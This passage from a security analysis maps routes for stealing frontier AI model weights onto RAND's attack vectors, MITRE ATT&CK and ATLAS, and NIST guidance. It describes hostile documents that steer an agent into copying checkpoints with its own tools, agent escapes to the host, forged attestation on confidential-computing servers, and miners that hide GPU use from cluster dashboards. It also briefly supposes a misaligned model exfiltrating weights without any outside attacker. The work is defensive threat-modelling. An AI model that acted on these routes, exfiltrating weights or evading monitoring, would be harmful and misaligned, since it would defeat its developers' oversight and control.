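The best documented case of interdiction involves the American government. An internal National Security Agency document from 2010 described how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the goods on. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. A photograph showed people opening a box with Cisco's logo. Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products. That is consistent with the document, since interdiction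 doesn't need the manufacturer's help.

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch illegal diversion to China. Reuters named Dell servers among the shipments, and Dell said it was not aware of such an initiative. Nobody alleged that the trackers could read data, but whoever planted them would have needed the same sort of access to a shipment as a spy planting a more harmful device.

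The most famous allegation of tampering is still in dispute. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made for the American server company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly shown a tampered board.

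RAND's supply chain examples include Chinese attacks on computer hardware, which RAND rightly qualifies with "allegedly". The NSA document is better evidence of interdiction than the Supermicro story.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 AI chip, including possible backdoors. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

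The Supermicro story is about tampering during manufacture, and the complaint against Nvidia is about the design, so neither accusation would be a case of interdiction even if true. A buyer could inspect a shipment for signs of opening and find nothing in either case.

### Attacks on confidential computing

A company may have to run its model in a building it doesn't control. Confidential computing is meant to help protect the model there. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from whoever operates the machine. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, that this protection is on, so the owner of the data can check before releasing a secret such as a decryption key.

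RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights, and RAND includes it in SL4. In the autumn of 2025, three academic projects showed how much the protection depends on keeping people away from the hardware:

| Project | Equipment | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) | About $50 | A small board between processor and memory can defeat protections from Intel and AMD on servers with DDR4 memory |
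| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Under $1,000 | Someone who records traffic to DDR4 memory can extract an attestation key from an Intel server |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix) | Under $1,000 | A similar method works on newer DDR5 servers from Intel and AMD, and can undermine Nvidia's confidential computing |

The Nvidia result is the most relevant to weight theft. Nvidia's accelerators depend partly on the server's processor to prove that the whole machine is in a protected state. An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can forge that proof, and a model's owner might then release the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. As with the side channels above, the attacker targets a small secret in order to get the weights.

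Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk. These replies describe the products fairly, but they mean that a data centre has to rely on guards and locks for protection that a customer might have expected from the chip. *Security Architecture Overview* lists the same exclusion as a gap between commercial accelerators and SL5.

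The attacks require control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware, so a dishonest operator or technician is much better placed to carry them out than a burglar. The researchers worked on their own machines, and none of them stole a frontier model.

They cast some doubt on the judgement in RAND's 2024 catalog that probably only large organisations with experience of physical attacks would develop the expertise to defeat hardware protection. University teams carried out these particular attacks with equipment that cost less than many laptops. Attackers would still need specialist knowledge and access to the machine, which are serious obstacles, but they would not need much money.

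### How exposed AI data centres are

Public assessments of AI data centres' physical security are scarce, and some are more about sabotage than theft. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, warned in April 2025 that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months, and that the sites were also vulnerable to espionage. It relied heavily on interviews, many of them anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. A site that is easy to damage isn't necessarily easy to steal from, because an attacker can damage equipment from outside the fence but usually has to get much closer to plant a device on a server.

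RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It also warns that companies will find weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil. The same presumably applies to a foreign company that puts a cluster in such a country, where the government may control the police, the power supply and the customs office that every server passes through.

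*Security Architecture Overview* proposes methods from government buildings that hold classified information, including double-door entrances that let one person through at a time, shielding against radio leaks, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. How many of the government's rules a company should follow depends on whether it is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the loss of research secrets.

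A company can add guards and doors to an existing site, though shielding is harder to retrofit. The chips take the longest, because the SL5 design needs accelerators that protect their own memory even from someone with physical access, and such features take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets out the aim of letting American AI companies activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Companies can do this only if chipmakers have built the protection into the hardware long before that decision.

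## How does MITRE ATLAS, the matrix for AI systems, treat stolen weights?

ATT&CK doesn't cover copying a model by sending it queries, so it has no match for two of RAND's five AI-specific vectors, model extraction and model distillation. MITRE covers such attacks in a separate matrix, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). ATLAS also has short entries on intruders who copy the weight file itself, but MITRE refers readers to ATT&CK for the details.

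### A second matrix built like ATT&CK

MITRE and Microsoft began the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. It uses ATT&CK's layout, with tactics as columns and techniques beneath them. MITRE adds case studies, each listing the steps of one attack or test and the technique for each step.

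Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers every degree of access to a model, from sending queries to a public service to knowing all its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation for an attack on a model, such as training a substitute to practise on.

The matrix has grown quickly:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
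|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (v2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 (v5.4.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE, the first from its release note *October 2021* (2021). The 2026 figures are second-hand, with February's taken from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* and May's from CyberDefenders. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a total of 170 techniques, apparently because it counts sub-techniques too.

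The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by about half from September 2025 to May 2026, while ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix grew by 5 per cent in the year to October 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a count soon goes out of date and needs a release number. Details of the entries below come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the matrix.

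The tactics have changed more than the totals show. In 2021 MITRE imported all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics at the time, then evidently dropped some and later restored them. The current Lateral Movement tactic dates only from October 2025. Before that, ATLAS had no column for an intruder moving from one machine to another inside a company, a step that many thefts of weights over a network would involve. The restored tactic is quite relevant to such thefts, since MITRE says intruders may head for model registries (stores of finished models), experiment trackers and training pipelines.

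The links between ATLAS and ATT&CK are slightly out of date. MITRE still links ATLAS's single Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005, which is now ATT&CK's Stealth tactic, and ATLAS has no counterpart to ATT&CK's Defense Impairment tactic. MITRE also defines the ATLAS tactic more narrowly, as avoiding security software that uses AI. Switching off ordinary logging before copying the weights would therefore fit Defense Impairment in ATT&CK but not Defense Evasion in ATLAS.

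### The stolen checkpoint in ATLAS

The invented theft from the start of this comparison, in which an attacker tricks an engineer out of a password and copies a checkpoint from cloud storage, can be described in ATLAS from beginning to end:

| Step | ATLAS entry | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends the false link | Phishing | Deceptive electronic messages, including some that use AI-generated text or voices |
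| Attacker signs in as the engineer | Valid Accounts | Misuse of existing passwords and access keys |
| Attacker finds the checkpoint | Discover AI Artifacts | Searching private systems for software, data stores and collections of models |
| Attacker takes the checkpoint | AI Artifact Collection | Gathering models, datasets and records of a model's use |
| Attacker sends the file out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Any theft of AI artifacts by conventional hacking |
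| Attacker can examine the whole model | Full AI Model Access | Complete knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters |
| Company loses control of its product | AI Intellectual Property Theft | Economic harm from stolen models or data |

ATLAS describes this theft better than ATT&CK in that its labels show the attacker was after an AI system, but they don't show whether the attacker took weights. "AI artifacts" include datasets and software, so a stolen checkpoint and a stolen set of training examples both count as AI Artifact Collection. Anyone counting weight thefts would have to read the description of each incident.

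Four of these techniques deal most directly with taking the file: Discover AI Artifacts, AI Artifact Collection, Full AI Model Access and Exfiltration via Cyber Means. All four date from May 2021. They made up 13 per cent of the matrix's 30 techniques in October 2021 and about 4 per cent of its 101 techniques in May 2026. MITRE has revised parts of the matrix many times since 2021, but most of the added techniques cover other subjects.

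ATLAS covers weight theft only briefly. The description of its Exfiltration via Cyber Means technique is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic. By contrast, the entry for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, lists nine common strategies and describes automated methods.

This division of labour makes sense for MITRE, because an intruder sends out a checkpoint in much the same way as a customer database, and a second description would only duplicate ATT&CK. But ATT&CK's general entries don't cover what is particular to weight files, such as their size or the spare copies that training leaves behind, which leaves a gap for companies that guard weights. RAND has a separate vector for spare copies, but neither MITRE matrix has an equivalent.

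The membership of MITRE's project may also explain the emphasis. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for helping with the latest phase of work, including five banks, a hospital company, several security firms and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank mostly has to worry about attacks on the AI systems it uses, and may have no frontier weights to lose.

### What a stolen model is for

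ATLAS often describes a stolen model as a means of carrying out a further attack. Under Full AI Model Access, MITRE says that intruders may take a model to prepare inputs that fool it and test them where the owner can't see. Such inputs are most effective when attackers have the model itself, because they can use its parameters directly to adjust the inputs.

CyberDefenders gives an example from 2020, when Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it enough to build a working copy, which they wanted only for finding inputs that the copy handled badly. They then used those inputs to make the original model approve requests it should have refused.

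The goal of stealing frontier weights is usually to have a copy of the model. MITRE covers this case under AI Intellectual Property Theft, but only as a commercial loss, in which the thief can use the model as much as they like without paying the owner. RAND is concerned more broadly that a stolen model could threaten public safety or national security.

ATLAS has an entry for societal harm, but MITRE's example is children who see vulgar content. Another entry covers attackers who obtain generative AI models for their own operations, including models without safety restrictions. MITRE mentions open models, commercial services and models that criminals advertise, but not stolen ones. An analyst could combine these entries to describe the misuse of stolen weights, though nothing in them would prompt that.

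### RAND's five AI-specific vectors

The table matches the five vectors to ATLAS by the same rules as the ATT&CK crosswalk, and the ratings are again judgements.

| RAND vector | Nearest ATLAS entries | Match in ATLAS | Match in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws in the ML stack | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Close | Partial |
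| Prompt-triggered code execution | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation; Command and Scripting Interpreter | Partial | Partial |
| Model extraction | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Partial | None |
| Model distillation | Extract AI Model; Train Proxy via Replication | Close | None |

ATLAS is clearly the better match for this category. It covers all five vectors at least in part, and two of them closely.

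#### The same word for two attacks

Matching the last two vectors to MITRE's techniques by name would pair the wrong entries. MITRE's Extract AI Model describes what RAND calls distillation, in which the attacker collects a model's answers and trains a separate model on them. RAND uses the similar term "model extraction" for recovering the weights themselves.

Confusing MITRE's Extract AI Model with RAND's extraction could affect a judgement of risk. MITRE marks Extract AI Model as something attackers have done in a real incident, but the technique refers to imitating a model, so this isn't evidence that anyone has recovered a frontier model's weights through its public interface. The nearest entry for RAND's extraction is the parent technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which also covers attempts to learn about a model's training data.

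MITRE describes imitation a second time, in almost the same words, as Train Proxy via Replication. Only the purpose differs: here the attacker wants a substitute model on which to develop attacks. A defender who watches for suspicious queries can't see that purpose, and the queries may be identical in both cases.

A third scheme is the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. RAND consulted a 2023 draft of it. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life cycle, so it is closer to a set of definitions than to a record of intrusions. NIST discusses model extraction among privacy attacks and uses the term to mean learning about a model's architecture and parameters through queries, which is closer to RAND's usage than to MITRE's. Because these usages differ, a company that reports an "extraction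 attack" should say whether the attacker recovered parameters or trained an imitation.

#### Supply chains, prompts and software flaws

MITRE divides AI Supply Chain Compromise into hardware, software, data, models, container registries and tools for AI agents. A container registry stores packaged software that a company's machines download and run. RAND's vector covers largely the same attacks, and MITRE's finer division helps a company that wants to check its suppliers one type at a time.

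MITRE includes attacks with other aims, however, such as poisoning training data. A component that runs hostile code inside the developer's systems is more relevant to weight theft. In December 2022, for example, attackers got a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, software for building and training models. The package copied files smaller than 100 kilobytes, including login keys. It could not have taken a frontier model's weights, but a stolen key might have helped someone reach them.

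MITRE also has separate entries for what happens after the component arrives. Its *AI Artifacts* describes models or data that contain malware and can give an attacker full control of a system. These files are often kept in shared stores, so one bad file can affect every machine that downloads it. RAND's single vector could therefore need two or three ATLAS labels, one for how the component got in and the rest for what it did.

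ATLAS spreads prompt-triggered code execution, one of RAND's attack vectors, over several techniques, separating the hostile prompt, the use of the model's tools, and the commands that finally run. In one ATLAS case study, a user of MathGPT, an application that solved mathematics problems by writing and running code, entered prompts that exposed the application's access key for OpenAI's GPT-3. The key would have let an outsider use GPT-3, with the usage charged to the application's account. It gave no access to the weights, which were on OpenAI's systems. RAND's vector matters most where the code runs on a machine that holds the weights or can access them.

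Existing flaws in the ML stack have the weakest match in ATLAS. The nearest entry, Exploit Public-Facing Application, describes websites, databases and web servers in general terms and does not mention AI.

#### Agreement between the lists

RAND drew on ATLAS when it structured its attack vectors, so the two lists are not independent judgements about which AI-specific attacks matter. They also share evidence. RAND cites ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed AI servers, under the ML supply chain, and ATLAS includes it as a case study. Someone taking examples from both lists could easily count the same campaign twice.

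Most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of the five AI-specific vectors was very uncertain, both at the time and for the future. RAND calls this uncertainty a major concern for anyone who wants assurance about security. A close match in ATLAS doesn't reduce it, because a match shows only that MITRE has described the same kind of attack.

### Poisoning, evasion and break-ins

Much of ATLAS concerns attacks that RAND deliberately leaves out. It covers poisoned training data, evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it), and attempts to overload an AI service or run up its costs. Several entries apply mainly to models that classify images or detect malware. Someone trying to steal a language model's weights has little use for these techniques unless a model is guarding the weights, an exception RAND also makes.

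In ATLAS's Physical Environment Access entry, the attacker changes what a model's cameras or other sensors record. The Physical Countermeasures entry covers things like printed stickers, disguises and laser pointers. Despite their names, neither entry is about entering a data centre. Tampered AI hardware appears under the supply chain, but its description is only two sentences long.

ATLAS also has little coverage of attacks that work through people. Its Phishing entry has a sub-technique for deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, voices or videos of real people, and the examples include the engineering firm Arup's loss of a reported $25 million. The entry would help a company prepare for an attacker who phones an engineer while imitating a manager's voice, but not much for an engineer who has agreed to sell access or an investor with influence over the company. RAND lists 12 vectors for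 physical access and human intelligence. ATT&CK covers these poorly, and ATLAS adds very little.

A company could use ATLAS for attacks on the model and its supply chain, ATT&CK for the intruder's route through the network, and RAND's list for the people and buildings around it. If the company used only ATLAS because the asset is an AI model, it would miss most of the ways to steal it.

### Do the new agent techniques open routes to weights?

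Most of MITRE's recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents, systems that use a language model to take actions such as reading files, browsing the web or running code. In September 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, to add 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents and the data they draw on. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. Later releases also covered harmful tools and wasteful tasks.

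The last column of this table is an inference about frontier weights, which the entries themselves generally don't discuss.

| Addition | What the attacker does | Relevance to weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants misleading content in an agent's memory or conversation | Indirect, as a way to control the agent |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent to find passwords and keys in the systems it can read | High if a key opens the weight store |
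| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets an agent to send data out with its own tools | High if the agent can reach checkpoints |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Lures a browsing agent into unsafe clicks or downloads | Possible first foothold |
| Escape to Host | Breaks out of an isolated environment onto the machine beneath | High if that machine handles weights |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets an agent to delete files | None; this is sabotage |
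| Agentic Resource Consumption | Makes an agent waste computing power and money | None |

An anonymous web page, *MITRE Corporation*, dates the Escape to Host technique in ATLAS to February 2026. The technique is much older in ATT&CK, where it covers breaking out of containers and virtual machines. Such overlap is typical of the additions to ATLAS, several of which are familiar intrusions carried out through an agent.

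For most companies, the new entries concern harms other than weight theft. Zenity writes about agents in procurement, customer support and finance, which can leak business records or misuse a password but have no access to frontier weights. At an AI developer, however, an agent that helps engineers with training runs might have permission to read checkpoints or start transfers between storage systems. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them attractive to intruders.

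The most important addition for weight theft is probably Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, because RAND's list doesn't clearly cover it. RAND includes prompt injection only when it leads to code execution. But a hostile document could cause an agent to copy a checkpoint somewhere the attacker can reach, using a file-transfer tool the agent already has. The attacker would then have stolen the weights without running any code of their own. An analyst could stretch RAND's vector to cover the tool's own code, or call the agent's broad permissions a faulty configuration, but neither label describes the attack well. RAND published its list in May 2024, when few companies gave agents this kind of access.

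The size of the weights limits the danger, because a manipulated agent would need a tool built for large transfers to steal them. Where a company restricts such tools, credential harvesting is the more plausible threat. The restrictions that protect weights from a careless engineer should also work against such an agent, if the company applies them to agents' accounts.

Another addition, a technique called AI Service API, covers hiding an intruder's communications. It is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building agents. According to Zenity, the traffic blends into legitimate use of AI. This could help a thief at any stage after the initial break-in, especially at a company whose staff and software contact AI services all day. But it isn't a way to reach the weights, so RAND would count it as another part of the kill chain.

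Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes a method that could be useful for analyzing weight theft. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts without constant human supervision. MITRE's team mapped incidents involving it to ATLAS, drew the sequence of steps and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. A developer could do the same with its own agents by tracing the routes from a hostile document to the weight store and looking for permissions that several routes share. The OpenClaw results wouldn't transfer directly, since a personal agent and a training cluster give an attacker very different access.

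Of MITRE's 2026 additions, AI Service Proxies, added in March, has the clearest link to RAND's catalog. These proxies are businesses that resell access to frontier models, some of it from accounts that criminals have hijacked. They spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes a large distillation campaign harder to spot. The entry shows why limiting each customer's queries may not be enough, which RAND's short label "model distillation" doesn't convey.

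MITRE's agent entries generally assume that an adversary is manipulating the agent. The SL5 standard also allows for a misaligned model that acts without an outside attacker. In that case, a security team could use MITRE's technique for exfiltration through an agent's tools to describe what the agent did, but the team would have no intruder to trace or hostile prompt to block. Limits on what the agent can read and send would still apply.

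## Do the cloud matrices cover training and serving clusters?

ATT&CK's cloud and container matrices cover only part of an ML cluster, which is the linked accelerators, storage, network and scheduling software on which a company trains or serves its models. Their techniques fit the cluster's cloud storage and containers well, but none fit the accelerators' memory or the small controllers through which administrators manage the machines remotely.

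### What the two matrices contain

Each of the two matrices shows only the techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix that MITRE has tagged for that kind of system. A container packages an application with the software it depends on, and Kubernetes assigns each container to a machine.

Microsoft had its own threat matrix for Kubernetes before it helped MITRE build one for containers. According to Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021), the two differ because MITRE accepted only techniques that attackers had used in real attacks. Microsoft's example of such an attack is a campaign to mine cryptocurrency on other people's clusters. The attackers used exposed interfaces, started new containers with names like those of legitimate ones, and listed the secrets stored in Kubernetes.

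Cryptocurrency miners want computing power and have little reason to steal large files, which may partly explain what MITRE's containers matrix leaves out. In August 2026, the matrix listed ten tactics, including Persistence with seven techniques and Lateral Movement with one, but it had no column for Collection, Command and Control, or Exfiltration. A security team using only this matrix could trace an intruder into a container that holds weights but would have no entry for the theft.

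The cloud matrix fills much of that gap. It includes Data from Cloud Storage and Transfer Data to Cloud Account, in which the intruder copies data to another account with the same provider. The second technique matters for weight theft because the copy may never cross the company's own network, where a bandwidth limit could slow it.

MITRE extended this coverage in version 18 of ATT&CK, which SecurityWeek reported added techniques for Kubernetes, cloud databases and CI/CD pipelines, which automatically build, test and release software. The new technique Poisoned Pipeline Execution covers an attacker who inserts malicious code into a pipeline. It fits ML clusters well, because a pipeline that installs software on the cluster may hold credentials that also give access to the checkpoint store. The database technique is less relevant, because companies usually keep weights as files.

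For version 20, MITRE announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in Enterprise, along with a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An attacker who uses AI isn't necessarily attacking an AI system, so some of these additions may not cover a company's cluster. The release also revised 33 of Enterprise's data components, the types of records MITRE bases its detection rules on. They include file access, network traffic and firmware changes, but none is specific to accelerators.

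### Where the weights are

The table covers a cluster layer by layer. The ratings are judgements, as in the earlier crosswalks, and apply only to the cloud and container matrices.

| Layer | What an intruder could find | Nearest technique | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage | Complete copies of the weights, often several | Data from Cloud Storage | Good in a cloud; none for a cluster's own file system |
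| Job scheduler | No weights, but a way to start programs beside them | Container Orchestration Job | Good for Kubernetes, generic for other schedulers |
| Container runtime | Weights in attached storage and in the running program | Escape to Host; Deploy Container | Good |
| Accelerator memory | Weights in use, often split over many accelerators | None | None |
| High-speed interconnect | Pieces of the weights in transit | Network Sniffing | Generic |
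| Management controllers | No weights, but control of the machine | None | None |
| Model registry | Finished models and their earlier versions | Data from Information Repositories | Generic |
| Inference server | A complete model, ready to run | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Generic |

The full Enterprise matrix covers these clusters somewhat better than the cloud matrices do. Its Data from Network Shared Drive technique, for example, could describe theft from a cluster's own file system, although MITRE wrote it for ordinary shared folders.

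The difference between those two kinds of storage affects how a company protects its checkpoints. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance for NIST, describes the parallel file systems that supercomputers use, which let many machines read and write at once, at up to terabytes per second. Each connected machine's operating system usually enforces the access rules, so a rogue machine that connects has complete control of all the data, whatever the file permissions.

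These file systems also lead users to make extra copies. They slow down as they fill up, so some administrators delete files past a certain age, and users who want to keep their results have to move them to long-term storage. Guo and colleagues note that sites often don't back up user data by default, so users have to keep their own copies. RAND's vector for additional, less secure copies covers this weakness.

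A scheduler acts on behalf of users and has high privileges, though it holds no weights. Guo and colleagues warn that, in some configurations, full administrative rights on one compute node may in effect extend to every system in the cluster. ATT&CK's Container Orchestration Job covers the misuse of scheduled jobs in Kubernetes. Many research clusters use Slurm, a scheduler for batch jobs, and an analyst would have to classify its misuse under the general technique for scheduled tasks.

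The interconnect is the fast network between accelerators. To save time, machines on it can read and write each other's memory directly, without going through the operating system's kernel. Guo and colleagues point out that this bypasses the kernel's protections. Network Sniffing describes the attacker's act in general terms, but monitoring software that relies on the kernel might record nothing. Enterprise also has an Adversary-in-the-Middle technique for intruders who place themselves between two machines. Its four sub-techniques concern Wi-Fi and ordinary office network protocols.

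Management controllers are small computers on a server's circuit board that work independently of its main processor and software. Administrators use them to restart a machine that has stopped responding or to install a new operating system. An intruder who controls one could replace the system that protects the weights. Guo and colleagues recommend putting the controllers on their own network, which only authorised administrators can reach.

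Attackers have already used a flaw in such controllers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC, controller software that several server makers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025 but didn't identify the victims.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers in the ShadowRay campaign broke into servers running the Ray framework through Ray's job interface, which runs any program a caller submits and, in the affected setups, requires no login. Ray's maintainers don't consider this a flaw, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. There was still no fixed version when *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new wave of attacks.

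The first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and reached victims in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) maps it to ten techniques, such as exploiting a public-facing application, stealing password hashes and hijacking computing power. None is specific to a scheduler, and none falls under Collection or Exfiltration. Lumelsky and Elbaz, whose company Oligo Security discovered the campaign, say the attackers also took secrets and data from running AI workloads. A company that judged the danger by MITRE's labels would see cryptocurrency mining and overlook this reported theft.

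The second campaign may have begun in September 2024, and Oligo found it in early November 2025. The attackers kept their malware on GitLab, a code-sharing site, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. They had resumed the campaign from the rival site GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they opened a new account within two hours.

After entering a cluster, the attackers used Ray to list its working machines and submitted a job for each one. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this lateral movement, but the attackers didn't exploit another flaw or steal a password to move between machines, so a defender who watches only for those signs would miss it. Container Orchestration Job is the closest ATT&CK entry, although MITRE wrote it for container systems and doesn't file it under Lateral Movement.

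Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary models on some of the machines, and one server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They say the attackers could have stolen the models, but they don't report that anyone did. They do report the theft of database credentials, which gave full access to a database behind a live application.

The attackers also misled the cluster's own monitoring. They usually used only about 60 per cent of the processors. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. A defender therefore needs to check the scheduler's figures against a second source, such as the accelerator's driver.

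Oligo sells security software for running applications, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count covers servers that outsiders can contact, including decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised.

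A frontier developer would be unlikely to leave Ray open to the internet, but a closed network only keeps outsiders away from the interface. An intruder already inside, perhaps with an engineer's password, could still submit jobs freely unless the company has added its own login. The ATT&CK label would then be Exploitation of Remote Services, and the company's patching record would not indicate the risk.

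### Flaws that researchers found

Researchers have found other serious flaws in the software and chips that run models. The table puts them beside the attacks described above.

| Case | Disclosed | What it exposed | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | March 2024 | Computing power, secrets and data on Ray clusters | Yes, from September 2023 |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | November 2025 | The same, including models on some machines | Yes; no confirmed theft of weights |
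| AMI MegaRAC | March 2025 | Control of servers through their management controllers | Yes, according to CISA |
| LeftoverLocals | January 2024 | Data that another program left in a graphics processor | None reported at disclosure |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | September 2024 and July 2025 | The host machine, from inside a container | None reported at disclosure |
| NVIDIA Triton | August 2025 | An inference server and its models | None reported at disclosure |
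| ShadowMQ | November 2025 | Several inference servers with the same copied code | None reported at disclosure |
| vLLM | Early 2026 | An inference server that accepts images or video | None reported at disclosure |

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, showed that some graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their small, fast working memory between programs, a flaw called LeftoverLocals. The firm's researchers recovered enough data from a shared AMD card to reconstruct a chatbot's answer to another user. About 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters.

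LeftoverLocals leaks conversations more than weights, and NVIDIA's chips were not affected. It still matters for a catalog because the attacker only needs to run a program on the same chip, without a flaw in the victim's program or access to the victim's files. RAND's side-channel vector covers LeftoverLocals reasonably well, but ATT&CK doesn't have a technique for it.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processors, and it needs high privileges on the host machine to do so. In September 2024, the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw that could let a malicious container image reach the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed another flaw, NVIDIAScape, that could let an image take over the host. The danger is greatest where several customers share a machine, because one customer's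 container could then reach another's models.

Inference servers are the most direct target, because each holds a working copy of a model and must accept requests from outside. Wiz found a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton that let an attacker take over the server without logging in, and named model theft as one consequence. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in August 2025.

Oligo's ShadowMQ research found the same unsafe way of receiving data in several inference projects, including Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The flaw spread when developers copied code from one project to another. In early 2026, vLLM's maintainers disclosed a different flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1, that could lead to code execution when a server running models for images or video processed a crafted media file.

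All the inference server flaws fit RAND's vector for existing flaws in the ML stack, but their ATT&CK technique depends on where the attacker connects. An attack using a media file sent to a public service falls under Exploit Public-Facing Application. ShadowMQ mostly affects connections between parts of a serving system, so an attack on it from inside the network would count as Exploitation of Remote Services. A company whose coverage map has a single label for "inference server flaws" could easily check its public endpoints and forget the internal connections.

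### NIST's four zones

Guo and colleagues organise their guidance by location. They divide a high-performance computing system into four zones and discuss the threats to each:

| Zone | What it contains | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Machines for logging in and transferring data | Password guessing, session hijacking, malicious downloads |
| Management | Schedulers, administration servers and logs | Privilege escalation through processes that act for users |
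| High-performance computing | Compute nodes, accelerators and the fast network | Leaks between users, container escape, loss of kernel protection |
| Data storage | Parallel and archival file systems | Corrupted or deleted data, mishandling by legitimate users |

One advantage of this arrangement over ATT&CK's for protecting weights is that a company can check whether weights ever enter each zone, and then look at the threats. ATT&CK's tactics describe an intruder's aims, so a team has to work out which parts of the cluster a technique could affect.

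The guidance also covers dangers that MITRE's two matrices omit. Guo and colleagues warn that a finished job may leave data behind in a machine's memory and graphics processors. They recommend resetting the processors between jobs and restarting nodes. Their advice was published in February 2024, a month after the LeftoverLocals disclosure, but it applies more generally than to that flaw.

They also note that many sites don't put a conventional firewall in front of their data transfer machines, because it would slow them down. These machines would be unusually convenient for an attacker who wants to move terabytes. ATT&CK includes techniques for sending data out, but none is specific to a cluster's dedicated data transfer machines.

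Guo and colleagues wrote the guidance mainly for scientific computing centres, where many research groups share one system, and they don't discuss model registries or inference servers. They list threats without saying which attackers could carry them out, so a company can't use the zones to choose a security level the way it can use RAND's vectors. They call the guidance a conceptual guide, not a checklist.

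NIST has since proposed specific controls in its draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which names training large AI models as one use of such systems. The overlay adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53, which the SL5 standard also builds on, so a company could compare the two documents control by control. But the overlay starts from the catalog's moderate baseline, which is for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. A developer that expects attacks from the most capable states would need considerably more protection.

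### Is a generic technique enough?

One could object that MITRE doesn't need special entries for ML clusters, because a container escape is the same technique whether the container holds a website or a language model, and each additional entry makes the matrix harder to use.

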